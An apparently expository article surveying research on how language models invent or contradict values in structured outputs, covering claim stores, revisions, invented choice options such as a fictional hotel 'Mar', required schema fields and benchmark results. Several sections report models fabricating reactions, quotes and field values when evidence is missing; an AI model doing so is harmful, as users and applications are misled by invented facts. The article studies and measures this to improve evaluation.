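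With the dialogue available, the store still helped DeepSeek-V3 a lot but made almost no difference to GPT-5. A list of earlier claims may be most useful to models that struggle to find the relevant statement in a long text. With GPT-5, the simple judge even beat VISTA. The judge's high score with Llama-3.1-8B is misleading because that model called nearly every dialogue contradictory.

On one of the original datasets, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy was 81.7% with or without the store. Most replies in that dataset depend only on the document for the current turn, so a checker can do well there without remembering anything.

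### What the store misses

VISTA extracts claims from the assistant's messages but not the user's, so in a booking conversation it misses details the user decides, such as how many nights to stay. It also has no step for removing a claim that is no longer true.

Suppose the assistant in the Lisbon example had confirmed "You're staying for two nights" and this claim had been added to the store. If the user then changes the stay to three nights and the assistant correctly writes "three nights", the new claim conflicts with the store, while the outdated 2 on the card matches it. Giving the model the full dialogue should help because it includes the user's change. But the experiment only tested cases where speakers contradicted themselves, so the results don't show how often a checker would mistake a legitimate change for an error.

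The store can also miss contradictions between the assistant's own replies. If the assistant makes up a claim that breakfast is free, VISTA should mark the claim as lacking evidence and keep it out of the store. If the assistant later denies that breakfast is included, the denial contradicts nothing in the store. To catch such reversals, a checker needs one list of established facts and another of what the assistant has told the user.

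*SKG-Eval* (Shil and Samui, 2026) addresses changes of mind. A language model converts each turn into triples, such as ("brand", "has slogan", "Morning Spark: Fueling your day"), and a program compares new triples with old ones. The model also marks each property as exclusive, meaning it can have only one value at a time, or additive. For a hotel stay, the number of nights would be exclusive, but requested amenities would be additive, because a user who asks for a pool and later mentions parking probably wants both.

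In one example, a user asks to change the slogan to "Morning Spark: Relax and unwind". The program would normally treat the old and new slogans as a conflict. A filter classifies the request as a revision and excludes the old slogan from the comparison, so the assistant isn't penalised for following the user's instruction.

Shil and Samui's examples of revisions contain clear signals, such as "change that to" or "instead use", but many corrections don't. If the user in Lisbon writes "My sister is flying home on the 17th, so I'll stay until then", the stay grows to three nights, though the message mentions neither nights nor a change. The filter is also temporary, and the old slogan stays in the graph for later turns. Unless the program recognises the revision again, it may compare a correct reply with the old slogan and report a conflict.

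### Contradiction by a shifted qualifier

Some contradictions keep the main fact but change its scope. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines self-contradiction as a later turn that conflicts with an earlier correct claim "by shifting a qualifier or reframing". Suppose an assistant tells the user that Alta includes breakfast on weekdays and later produces a card with `breakfast_included` set to true. The stay begins on Friday 14 May 2027, so two of the three breakfasts fall on a weekend. A search for "breakfast included" finds support for the card, but the card omits the restriction to weekdays.

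A true-or-false field makes this kind of error easy because it has no room for the condition. The assistant could mention the condition in the prose, or the developer could add a field for it. (What happens when the sentence has the qualifier and the card doesn't is a question of agreement between the two.)

*RankJudge* tests whether judges can find such flaws. Each item is a pair of conversations about the same documents, one of which contains a single flaw. The judge has to pick the better conversation, locate the flawed turn and choose the type of flaw from seven options. It gets credit only if all three answers are correct.

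The final set has 652 pairs, 88 of them with self-contradictions. Tang and colleagues ranked 21 judges by Elo rating, from 762 for gpt-oss-20b to 1959 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The ratings combine all seven flaws, so they don't show how accurate each judge is on contradictions alone.

In an earlier filtering step, the researchers dropped every pair on which all the judges got the same result, because such pairs can't help rank the judges. This removed 52 of 156 pairs with a fabricated answer but only 2 of 96 with a self-contradiction, so on nearly every contradiction, at least one judge failed and at least one succeeded. Fabricated answers were among the easiest flaws to catch, probably because a judge can look for the claim in the document. To catch a self-contradiction, the judge has to compare two replies that may each look reasonable.

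The four weakest judges often mislabelled self-contradictions as evasion, a category for replies that avoid the central question. They may have noticed a problem with the turn without identifying the contradiction.

It is unclear how often models change qualifiers in practice. In the chatbot field test that Cho and colleagues describe, experts attributed only 1 of the 224 hallucinations to a changed modifier. The true number may be higher, since people also overlook small changes in wording.

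### Models that lose track of corrections

The subscription example is one of 35 tasks in *Hy-MultiTurn* that test whether a model uses the latest valid values. The conversations run from 25 to 76 turns. Users revise budgets, schedules and rules, sometimes return to an earlier value, and talk about unrelated things in between. At the end, the user asks for a complete plan, and three judges check each item.

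Ye, Tao and colleagues tested 22 model configurations between May and July 2026. Average scores, weighted by each item's importance, ranged from 19.6% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 90.0% for Grok 4.5. GPT-5.5 scored 84.9%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 53.8% despite doing well on most of the benchmark's other tasks. Newer models have appeared since, but the spread suggests that tracking corrections is partly a separate skill from those the other tasks test.

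These scores don't show how often the problem occurs in ordinary use, because the researchers had removed tasks that were easy for most models. They also checked 1,875 real conversations from a pool that already looked problematic. Of these, 643 had one of the six kinds of failure that the benchmark covers, and failures to combine the latest values were the fifth most common. Models more often failed to carry out a long list of accumulated instructions or misunderstood what a word such as "it" referred to.

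A further experiment suggests that models' own earlier replies are one cause of these errors. The researchers repeated the tasks with 17 models after removing the assistant's replies from the conversation, leaving only the user's messages. The average score on the tasks with revised values rose from 61.3% to 75.1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved from 50.1% to 73.9%, while Claude Opus 4.6 hardly changed, going from 87.8% to 87.3%. This was a single run with one judge, so small differences mean little, but an average gain of almost 14 points is hard to dismiss.

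Ye, Tao and colleagues explain the gain by pointing to the summaries and partial plans that models write along the way, which can preserve an old value that then competes with the user's later correction. If the assistant writes "two nights in Lisbon" after the user has changed the stay to three, the wrong number becomes the most recent one in the transcript. A checker that accepts any earlier message as a source will then approve the same error on the next card. An assistant's summary can serve as evidence of what the assistant told the user, but it can't change the user's request.

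Deleting the assistant's replies doesn't always help, because good replies can turn a user's passing remark into an explicit condition, which helps the model remember it. In another group of tasks, the user mentions an important detail once and much later makes a request that depends on it. For example, a user who mentioned owning a cat asks for flowers for the home, and many common flowers are poisonous to cats. Models scored 53.4% when the conversation contained replies written by GPT-5.5, but 41.2% when it contained only the user's messages.

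From the fourth turn onwards, simulated users in *K-FinHallu* sometimes ask the assistant to reconfirm an earlier statement. These questions don't follow a user's change of mind, and Cho and colleagues don't report separate scores for them. An evaluator could adapt them to test corrections by having the user change two nights to three and, after a few unrelated turns, ask how long the stay is. If the assistant answers "three" but the next card has 2, the model had the correction available but didn't apply it to the field.

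## Invented options in the choices offered to users

The Lisbon card offers a hotel called Mar that the search never returned. This is an error, because a list of search results should contain only hotels from the search. But if the same user asks how to spend a free afternoon, a helpful assistant needs to be able to suggest ideas nobody has mentioned, such as "Walk along the river" or "Take the train to Sintra", a nearby town.

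A field usually records something the user or a tool has already settled, so a value without a source is suspect. Options, however, are often meant to introduce something new for the user to decide on, so an evaluator has to work out what the assistant is offering before looking for a source.

### Four kinds of option and their tests

| What the option does | Example | What must support it |
|---|---|---|
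| Reports what exists | "Alta, 120 euros" | A tool result or document that lists the item with the same details |
| Restates what the user may have meant | "The Gold Card", after a question about "this credit card" | An unclear phrase from the user, and a candidate meaning in the conversation or retrieved documents |
| Suggests something new | "Take the train to Sintra" | A request that leaves room for ideas; the option must also respect the user's conditions |
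| Offers an action | "Hold the room until tomorrow" | A tool that can do it |

Each kind has borderline cases. Suppose a clinic's calendar is free from 10:00 to 12:00 and the assistant offers 10:30, a time the calendar doesn't list. If the conversation includes a rule that appointments last half an hour and follow one another, 10:30 is a derived value. If the clinic starts appointments only on the hour, the assistant has invented a slot. Without either rule, both readings of the calendar are reasonable, so the verdict should be "undetermined".

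When options restate what the user might mean, it is hard to decide how far to look for possible meanings. *A Small Model Asks Better* (He, Popa and Danilevsky, 2026) describes a user who asks whether the language that descended from Common Brittonic is still spoken. The retrieved documents cover three such languages: Welsh, Breton and Cornish. In one example, a model asks whether the user means Welsh, Cornish or Cumbric. Cumbric did descend from Common Brittonic, so the user could have meant it, and He et al. count the option as correct. It is still an invented option, because it does not come from the conversation. It is also a poor one in practice, since an assistant that relies on those documents cannot answer a user who picks it.

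Users can mistake a suggestion for a report of something that exists. "Take the train to Sintra" is an idea, but "Sintra tour, Saturday, 45 euros" describes a product, so the tour, day and price all need a source. "Sintra day tour" could be either, depending on the question. Under "What would you like to do on Saturday?" it is probably an idea, but under "Which tour shall I book?" the user will assume the tour exists.

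With offers of action, the unclear cases are those where something other than the assistant does the work. An assistant with no email tool might offer "Email me the confirmation" after a booking. If the booking tool's description mentions that the hotel emails every guest, the conversation supports the outcome. If it doesn't, the offer has no support, even if an email happens to arrive. (ToolHACE, a test set for hallucination detectors, has a separate class for offers of actions that no tool can perform.)

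One button can also combine several kinds of content. For example, the button "Book Alta at 120 euros" contains a price and an action, and the evaluator has to check both.

### How Claude Code asks its users

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a tool called AskUserQuestion that offers users choices. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude writes both the questions and the options, and the application displays them and returns the user's selections. Each call can contain one to four questions, with two to four options each. Anthropic warns developers that the options "won't always cover what users want" and advises them to add an "Other" choice that accepts text, and to send back the user's own words as the answer.

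*System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reprints the tool's schema and instructions. Claude should use the tool only for decisions that are the user's to make, not for facts it can check in the code. Every option needs a short label and a description of "what this option means or what will happen if chosen", so the description can contain both factual statements and promises. If Claude recommends an option, it puts that option first and adds "(Recommended)" to the label.

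The schema has no field for where an option came from, and it doesn't allow extra fields. Its optional `source` field identifies what prompted the question, such as a particular command, and is only for analytics.

One sample question in the schema is "Which library should we use for date formatting?" If Claude offers a library it knows from training, the option is a suggestion and needs no source in the project. If it offers "Keep the current library", the option makes sense only if the project already uses one. An evaluator would have to check the files Claude has read to tell whether it does.

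Anthropic tried two other designs first. In *Seeing like an agent* (Anthropic, April 2026), Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team explains that Claude could already ask questions in plain text, but answering them took users too long. The team first added a list of questions to the tool that Claude uses to present a finished plan. This confused Claude, because it had to provide a plan and ask questions about it at the same time. The user's answers might also conflict with the plan, and it was unclear whether Claude should then call the tool again.

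For the second design, the team asked Claude to write its questions as a bulleted list with the options in brackets, which the application would turn into buttons. Claude usually did this, but sometimes it added extra sentences, left out options or abandoned the format. The team then built a separate tool that Claude can call at any point. The tool displays the questions in a window and pauses the agent until the user answers.

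A separate tool was a sensible fix for these problems of format and convenience. Shihipar writes that it also helped ensure that Claude gave users several options. This gives users a choice, but it doesn't guarantee that every option is worth offering.

### Whether a minimum number of options encourages filler

A schema that requires a minimum number of options could lead a model to invent some when it has too few good ones. This is an inference from how the schemas work, not a measured effect.

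Suppose the user in Lisbon lowers the price limit to 130 euros, so that only Alta qualifies, and the assistant asks which hotel to book. The schema requires two options. If the decoder enforces this, the model can't close the list until it has written a second option. That option could be useful, such as "Raise the limit to 140 euros", or it could be the name of a plausible hotel that the conversation doesn't support. In general, if the conversation supports n hotels and the schema requires at least m options, where m > n, then at least m − n options must be something other than a supported hotel.

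AskUserQuestion isn't the only system that requires a minimum number of options. *IntentRL* (2026) trains research assistants to ask about a user's intent, and its prompt for generating clarifying questions requires two or three options for each. Users' preferences may also lead designers to set a minimum. In the search data analysed in *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* (2024), questions with only two suggested answers got low satisfaction ratings. Those with more did better, though no single number was consistently best. A designer might reasonably respond by requiring at least three, which would make filler more likely when only one or two good options exist.

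A minimum of two options may not do much harm. Claude's instructions discourage questions that don't involve a real decision, so if only one hotel is left, Claude may not need to ask which one the user wants. Many questions can also be answered with "yes" or "no", which gives two options. A minimum above two seems riskier.

Researchers could test this by giving a model conversations that support exactly one hotel, varying the required number of options from one to four, and counting the invented hotels. (Required fields may put similar pressure on single values, which an escape value such as "unknown" can relieve.)

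### Option precision and recall

An option list can be wrong in two ways: it can contain options that the conversation doesn't support, or leave out options that it does. Precision and recall measure the two separately. Let O be the set of options offered and G the set that the conversation supports as answers to the question. Then

precision = |O ∩ G| / |O| and recall = |O ∩ G| / |G|,

where |O ∩ G| is the number of options in both sets. On the Lisbon card, O contains Alta, Ribeira and Mar, while the search returned Alta, Ribeira and Norte. The scores depend on what counts as a match:

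| Matching rule | Options that match | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | Alta, Ribeira | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Name and price | Alta | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Mar lowers precision and the missing Norte lowers recall. Ribeira counts as a real hotel under the first rule but fails the second because the card shows the wrong price. The stricter rule is better for a booking, since the user is choosing a price as well as a hotel.

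The set G also has to reflect the user's latest conditions. With a limit of 130 euros, G would contain only Alta. The same card would then have a recall of 1 but a precision of 1/3 under either rule.

A limit on the number of options can also lower the maximum possible recall. If a search returns six suitable hotels and the tool allows four options, recall can't exceed 4/6. The two missing hotels shouldn't count as a failure by the model, but the user should still be able to see them.

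In *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a phone, agents sometimes asked a question without listing the choices visible on the screen, such as the colours in stock or the seating sections on a venue map. When an agent offers no options, recall is zero and precision is undefined.

Recall makes sense only if an evaluator can list the full set G. This is easy for search results and possible for the meanings of an unclear phrase, but not for open-ended suggestions, such as ways to spend an afternoon in Lisbon. For suggestions, an evaluator can measure only precision, which is the share that meet the user's conditions and contain no unsupported facts. Both measures should exclude "Other" because it isn't a claim.

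### What studies of clarifying questions have measured

There is very little direct evidence on how often assistants invent options. Most of it comes from research on clarifying questions, where a system asks what the user means before answering.

Early work dealt with web search. Bing displayed panels with a question and up to five clickable answers, such as "men", "women" and "kids" for a question about whom the user was shopping for. For *MIMICS* (2020), a dataset built from these panels, annotators rated each set of answers, then clicked on every answer and rated the results page it led to. The second rating can catch options that sound sensible but lead to no useful results.

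Krasakis, Yates and Kanoulas (2024), in *Corpus-informed Retrieval Augmented Generation of Clarifying Questions*, used *MIMICS* to train models that write answer options for clarifying questions. They define hallucination as offering options "that do not exist in the collection" of documents being searched. The documents in *MIMICS* didn't support most of its recorded answers, so a model trained on it would learn to offer things the search engine couldn't find.

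The usual scores in this research don't show whether a model invented its options, because they compare those options with the recorded ones and not with the documents. Krasakis and colleagues' models got an F1 score of only about 0.07 for exact matches, but an option that differs from the recorded one can still be well supported by the documents.

Kebir, Guigue and colleagues wrote in *RAC* (early 2026) that researchers had not systematically assessed whether clarifying questions were faithful to their sources. Their test removes the question wording to leave a statement, then uses an entailment model, which classifies whether one text supports another, to compare the statement with the retrieved passages. They also trained a model to prefer supported questions to unsupported ones, which they created by mixing in words from a model that hadn't seen the passages. On one dataset, this training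 raised the average support score from 79.1 to 81.7 out of 100. The score applies to the question as a whole, so it doesn't show which of several options lacks support.

He and colleagues do score individual options. They built a dataset of about 3,900 conversations, of which 1,071 end in an ambiguous request, and used a five-step pipeline to write the reference questions:

1. A language model identifies the unclear phrase, such as "this credit card".
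2. It extracts candidate meanings from the retrieved documents and earlier turns, with a short answer for each where possible.
3. It checks that each candidate fits the phrase and removes duplicates.
4. It writes the question. Two or three candidates appear with their answers, and four to eight as a plain list. For larger numbers, the model asks an open question.
5. A person reviews the result and corrects it.

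The fourth step can avoid the filler problem because the number of candidates determines the format. The researchers also prompt other models to ask an open question if the context supplies no concrete options.

They then tested several models on 104 ambiguous requests. The table shows how many each model recognised as ambiguous, and the precision and recall of its options for those requests.

| Model | Recognised | Precision | Recall |
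|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.1-3B, trained on the dataset | 95 | 92.7% | 85.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97 | 92.6% | 73.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84 | 89.0% | 68.4% |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 81.3% | 69.8% |
| Granite-4.1-3B, without training | 28 | 81.8% | 72.2% |

Precision is higher than recall in every row, so models left out good options more often than they offered bad ones. For models not trained on the dataset, the gap was wider when the request included retrieved documents. With documents, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 96.0% precision but only 63.9% recall. For the trained Granite-4.1-3B, the gap was narrower with documents, at 96.3% precision and 90.7% recall.

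The precision figures probably understate how often models invent options. An option can count as correct based on general knowledge, as the Cumbric example shows. The judge that checks whether an option is relevant sees the user's question and the option, but not the documents or the rest of the conversation, so an invented hotel with a plausible name might well pass. The share of ungrounded options could therefore be higher than the 7% that the best precision scores imply.

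*Ask Before You Optimize* (Ge, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that helps people turn business problems into mathematical ones. The assistant has to ask about facts missing from the description, such as whether a courier must return to the starting point. It offers three options, and a fourth lets the simulated user write a correction. In 132 of 1,129 choices, or 11.7%, none of the three fitted the user's situation. This is good evidence for including "Other", but it doesn't show how often the assistant invented options, because all three may have been reasonable guesses at what the user needed. A wrong guess also does little harm if the user can reject it.

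### When a user selects an invented option

Suppose the user in Lisbon clicks on Mar. The name comes from the assistant, and the user chose it only because it was on the card. The application sends the model "Mar" as the answer to "Which hotel would you like?", and the model calls the booking tool with that name. The value seems to pass the test for grounding, because a checker that searches the conversation will find Mar in the user's own turn, and the user is the right person to choose a hotel.

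The click establishes which option the user wants, but not whether Mar exists or has a room at 130 euros. When a user picks "Gold Card" as the meaning of "this credit card", however, that choice fully resolves what the phrase means. Choosing the train to Sintra makes it part of the user's plan, even though the assistant suggested it. Clicking on an offered action gives the assistant permission to take it, but the assistant still can't do so if it lacks the necessary tool.

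A click can misrepresent the user's wishes if there is no way to reject all the options. In another version of their experiment, Ge and colleagues removed the fourth choice and made the simulated user select the closest match, so the transcript could contain a requirement that the user didn't have. The assistant recovered all the important missing facts in 44.7% of runs, compared with 50.6% when the user could write a correction. The assistant sometimes asked different questions in the two versions, so the researchers don't attribute the whole difference to the fourth choice.

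Users may also check less carefully after answering questions. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing earbuds or planning a trip. Half received a recommendation directly, while the other half first answered two questions with two options each. Some recommendations contained a planted error that broke a stated requirement. For example, a user who preferred to install a smart lock without help might get a model that met this preference but took two weeks to arrive, when the deadline was one week.

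People who had answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each reply, compared with 81 seconds in the other group. They accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, while the other group accepted 39%. The group that answered questions accepted 60% of the faulty recommendations when the error concerned something they had been asked about and 43% when it didn't.

This study used only legitimate options, so it didn't test what happens when one is invented. Zheng and colleagues also can't tell whether answering the questions or receiving a more personal reply made people less careful. Still, an invented option would cause problems in the part of the reply that people checked least, so an evaluator shouldn't rely on the user to notice it.

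To keep a click from hiding an option's origin, an evaluator can grade each option when it first appears and store the verdict. The click goes into the record as a separate event:

```
{
  "option": "Mar",
  "kind": "reports what exists",
  "first_appearance": "assistant's hotel card",
  "source_before_card": null,
  "verdict_when_offered": "invented",
  "selected_by_user": true
}
```

When Mar appears in a later booking call, the checker looks up this record and finds no evidence that the hotel exists. If a new search then returns a hotel called Mar, later values can rely on that result, but the original option is still invented because the assistant had no source when it offered the hotel.

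The record has to show whether the user clicked an option or typed an answer. In Anthropic's example code for AskUserQuestion, both go back to Claude as plain text, so a clicked "Mar" and a typed "Mar" look the same. A user who types the name may already know the hotel. The assistant would still have to search for the hotel before offering a room or a price, but the name would have come from the user.

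## Why required fields lead models to invent values

The schema for the Lisbon card requires `breakfast_included` to be true or false, but nobody in the conversation mentions breakfast, so either value would be invented. If the model writes `true`, the user may expect a free breakfast, and if it writes `false`, the user may pass over a hotel that serves one.

The same problem can arise for any required field. If none of the values that the schema permits is stated in the conversation or can be derived from it, every output that matches the schema contains an unsupported value. Even a more capable model can't avoid this by reading the conversation more carefully, because it would have to break the schema, which constrained decoding prevents. Suppose that without constrained decoding, a model would write `null` with a probability of 90%, `true` with 7% and `false` with 3%. Once the decoder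 removes `null` and rescales the rest, the model writes `true` 70% of the time. The application can't tell from the output that the model would otherwise have written `null` 90% of the time.

An escape value, such as `null` or "unknown", gives the model a valid way to leave the field unfilled. Models differ greatly in how often they use one.

### The breakfast field written three ways

A developer could define the field in at least three ways, with every field required in each version:

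```
1.  "breakfast_included": {"type": "boolean"}

2.  "breakfast_included": {"type": ["boolean", "null"]}

3.  "breakfast_status":   {"type": "string",
                           "enum": ["stated", "not_stated"]},
    "breakfast_included": {"type": "boolean"}
```

The first version forces the model to invent a value when the conversation doesn't provide one, while the second lets it write `null`. OpenAI's developer guide describes allowing `null` as a way to imitate an optional field, because the company's structured outputs must include every field.

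A `null` doesn't show why the value is missing, though. The search results may not mention breakfast, they may conflict, or the model may have overlooked the answer. The status field in the third version can record the reason, and a developer can add values such as "conflicting". The status comes first because OpenAI's models write fields in schema order, so the model records whether the conversation has an answer before it writes one.

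The third version still requires a boolean, which the application has to ignore when the status is "not_stated". A safer design offers two alternative objects, one with a boolean and one with only a reason. One reply in *Structured output generating meaningless data*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, recommends this design for invoices and suggests "insufficient_info" as the second alternative.

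Sometimes a more precise definition makes the escape value unnecessary. If the field is called `breakfast_listed` and means "the search result lists breakfast", `false` is correct for a result that doesn't mention breakfast.

### A question without an answer, in three formats

Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, tested how models respond when a form asks for something the input doesn't contain. One set of inputs consists of forty social media posts with engagement counts, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of any reply. Thirteen models had to describe how people were reacting. Each model answered in three formats:

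1. Two to four sentences of prose.
2. JSON with an escape value in every field: "insufficient_evidence" for closed lists, and `null` for text and arrays.
3. JSON with required fields and no escape value. The model had to choose a sentiment from a closed list, give a minimum number of items in an array and supply a representative quote.

The models had no replies to read, so any concrete description of replies was fabricated. A program could therefore score the JSON without judging its content, but scoring the prose required a language model as judge. A second judge agreed with the first on 93% of answers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.61. The table shows how often each model fabricated a reaction, ordered from the lowest rate in prose to the highest.

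| Model | Prose | JSON with escape value | JSON without escape value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Phi-4 14B | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 98% | 100% | 100% |
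| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3.5 2B (each) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 shows the effect of the form most clearly. In prose, it almost always acknowledged that the replies were missing. It always used the form's escape value when there was one, but fabricated a reaction in all 40 trials when there wasn't. Seven of the thirteen models fabricated at least 92% of the time even in prose, so the question alone was usually enough to prompt fabrication and the form could add little. With 40 trials per cell, an observed rate of 100% is compatible with a true rate as low as about 91%.

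Haiku's rate was 0% because it refused in all 40 trials, writing a prose explanation instead of JSON. Opus refused in 39 of 53. These refusals are honest, but an application that needs JSON would treat them as failures. Oddly, Haiku fabricated more often when the schema included an escape value than when it didn't, perhaps because the problem is more obvious when the schema allows no honest answer.

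Only GPT-5.5 and Opus used the escape value reliably. Haiku and the larger Gemma used it about 40% of the time, and the other nine models 10% of the time or less.

In a follow-up with constrained decoding, five of the open models ran 40 trials each with the escape value available, and fabricated a reaction every time. They never used the escape value for sentiment, themes or the sample reaction, but two used it a total of twelve times for the level of controversy. The grammar makes the escape value available without making it likely, and in the three main fields the models' probabilities still favoured a concrete value. This is a simpler description than Usman's, which is that the models were declining to use the escape value where it would mean giving no answer.

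Usman also tried instructing models not to infer sentiment and to say when there was no reaction data. The instruction cut fabrication from 39% to 4% when models answered in prose on an earlier version of the task. With required fields and no escape value, it had no effect on four of six models, including GPT-5.5. Opus mostly avoided fabricating with or without it. Phi-4 went from 100% to 0% by writing `null` in every field, which the schema didn't allow and a constrained decoder would have blocked. There were only ten trials per model, but the instruction's failure is expected, since a model can't both obey it and match the schema.

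### Closed lists and text fields

In a second set of inputs, some required fields led to invented values more often than others. The inputs were twenty support tickets that recorded details such as priority and the number of earlier contacts, but had "call audio not transcribed" in place of the customer's words. The schema required a sentiment, a list of complaints and a quote. GPT-5.5 invented a sentiment in all 20 tickets, complaints in 3 and a quote in none.

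In the quote field, the model wrote "no quote available". A text field accepts almost any string, so the model could indicate that the quote was missing, which it couldn't do when choosing from a closed list of sentiments. Free text is still risky, because a dashboard might display "no quote available" as the customer's own words. An application can detect an agreed value such as `null` more easily than a disclaimer that the model words differently each time.

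The three Claude models fabricated nothing on the tickets in any format. Haiku and Sonnet refused to fill the required schema, while Opus returned its own JSON with the status "insufficient_data" and a reason. All three, and GPT-5.5, filled the fields correctly when the transcript was present, so their refusals depended on whether they had the evidence. Yet Sonnet had invented reactions to 90% of the social media posts. Usman suggests that training may discourage attributing invented statements to one person more than it discourages summarising a crowd. A developer can't assume that a model will behave the same way on different forms.

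Closed lists also cause errors when the user's answer isn't on the list. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models ordinary search tasks on live commercial services. One service described the options for a vehicle's condition as "used or new", although it also accepted a code for certified pre-owned cars. When the task called for certified pre-owned cars, models chose "used" in all 23 attempts. The search returned plausible results for a broader request than the user had made.

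The researchers then put the full vocabulary into the schema as a closed list, and this kind of error disappeared. This evidence supports using a complete list rather than no list. The list may also need "not stated" for when the user hasn't answered and "other" for when the answer doesn't fit.

### How far the test resembles ordinary use

Usman built the inputs to have no answer, so the rates don't show how often ordinary forms contain invented values. If the conversation can't fill a share u of required fields, and a model invents values for a share c of those, then the share of all required fields with invented values is u × c. If u is 2% and c is 100%, one required field in fifty has an invented value. If the gaps occur independently, a form with twenty required fields then has a 33% chance of containing at least one.

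The inputs also encourage guessing. Thousands of likes suggest approval, and a customer who has called three times about a high-priority problem may well be frustrated. Some graders might accept "frustrated" as an interpretation or call it undetermined, but nobody could defend a made-up quote as an interpretation.

Models can invent far fewer answers when it is more obvious that the input lacks the information. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) asked five models about facts that their input never stated and found no invented answers in 5,760 responses. Its models and questions differ from Usman's, so the comparison can't show what caused the difference. But it suggests that the high rates of invention in prose are partly due to questions that assume a reaction exists and inputs that hint at what it was.

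Evidence from more ordinary tasks points to large differences between models. Li and colleagues gave models a tool with twenty parameters, some of which they couldn't possibly know, such as a code for the next page of results. Two models filled at least one of these in every call, while five others never did. One model put an asterisk in every field, using a wildcard that the documentation doesn't mention. (The researchers are affiliated with the company whose service they used to reach the tools, but this result concerns the models.)

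The calls contained 5.4 parameters on average, and the models were free to leave most of them out. Some models will therefore fill a field just because it is there. If the field is required, models that would have left it empty have to fill it too.

### Separating invention from omission

*ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three states so that an evaluator can tell whether an empty field is correct. A field is *present* if it contains a value, *null* if it is explicitly empty and *missing* if it doesn't appear in the output. The evaluator compares each field's state in the output with its state in a reference answer written by a person.

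An error is an omission if the reference has a value and the output lacks the field, and an invention if the reference is null and the output has a value. On the Lisbon card, the reference for breakfast would be null, so both `true` and `false` would count as inventions. A program that treated null and missing as the same couldn't distinguish a model that reported finding no answer from one that skipped the field. But when a field is required and nullable, a valid output can't leave it out, so null covers both cases. A status field can restore the distinction if the model fills it in correctly.

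Ferguson and colleagues tested six models on 35 PDF documents, including loan agreements and company filings. Only 107 of 210 attempts produced valid JSON. In those 107 outputs, 72.9% of fields passed, but the valid outputs came disproportionately from easier documents. No model produced a valid output for the company filings, whose schema has 369 fields. The benchmark includes a method for separating inventions from omissions, but its main results combine them into one pass rate, so it gives no estimate of how common each is.

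Enforcing the schemas through the model providers' own software reduced valid outputs from 51% to 37%, partly because the providers rejected some schemas as too complex. All of them rejected the résumé schema, which had produced valid output 62% of the time when it was only part of the prompt. Adding escape values may make rejection more likely, because status fields and alternative objects make a schema larger.

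### Wrong values when the answer is available

Singh and colleagues studied a different problem in the Structured Output Benchmark. The benchmark's sources contain the answers, so a model doesn't have to invent anything to complete the form, but errors are still common. The table shows the model with the most accurate values for each kind of source.

| Source | Best model | Outputs matching the schema | Values exactly right | Average length of source |
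|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written text | GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 83.0% | 919 tokens |
| Images of documents | Gemma 4 31B | 99.5% | 67.2% | 527 tokens |
| Recorded meetings | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 23.7% | 7,373 tokens |

The models received the images and recordings as text, so the scores don't measure their ability to see or hear. Any output that broke the schema scored zero for its values, which accounts for a small part of the low score on meetings. The length of the meetings probably accounts for more, since the relevant remark may be one of hundreds.

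Some of the failed values differ from the reference only in wording, but others are real errors. One model invented a nationality, describing someone as an "American country music artist" when the source didn't mention one. Another replaced "around 30 minutes" with "A bit more than real time" and lost the figure. An escape value wouldn't fix these errors, because each field had an answer for the model to copy.

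### Placeholders that are correct by instruction

Some developers tell the model what to write when it can't find a value. *SO-Bench* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a test of extracting data from images, uses a prompt that forbids invented values and requires placeholders instead. The model first looks for a default in the schema. If there is none, it uses the first option for a closed list, "#" for text, 0 for a number, `false` for a true-or-false field or 1970-01-01 for a date. If the schema rules out a placeholder, the model picks the nearest permitted value.

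The researchers followed the same rules when they created the reference answers. If the Lisbon card used these rules, `breakfast_included: false` would be correct, and an evaluator whose list included the rule could call it grounded. But the user would still take it to mean that the hotel doesn't serve breakfast.

A developer can recognise "#" or a date in 1970 as a placeholder, but `false`, 0 and the first item in a list all look like real answers. If the list for a sentiment field began with "positive", every customer who expressed no opinion would appear satisfied. In a hotel search that allows one to four guests, a missing guest count would become one guest.

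People can easily mistake even a recognisable placeholder for an invented value. The forum thread about invoices began when a developer gave GPT-5.2 empty input and told it to "leave all fields at their default values". The developer complained that the result was nonsense, and someone replied that the 1970 in it looked like the requested default. The email field also contained something that wasn't an email address. The thread is weak evidence about the model, because the developer couldn't reproduce the problem through the programming interface.

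*SO-Bench* also doesn't measure how often models add unsupported fields. Its score is the share of reference fields that the model matched, so extra fields don't lower it. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched 73.1% of fields and got every field right in 18.9% of outputs, even though the scoring allowed some small differences.

*EVA-Bench* (2026), a framework for testing voice agents, accepts reasonable defaults that are standard for a tool, but gives its lowest rating when a fabricated value goes to a tool that creates, changes or cancels something. The rating applies even if the call succeeds, because the wrong value has reached the system of record. This distinction seems right, because a placeholder in a draft can be corrected later, while a booking tool may act on it immediately.

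### Evidence for the remedies

The simplest remedy is to remove fields that the task doesn't need. When Li and colleagues reduced their tool from twenty parameters to the three that mattered, calls contained three parameters on average. The Lisbon card could omit its breakfast field, since the user never asked about breakfast and the search returned no information about it.

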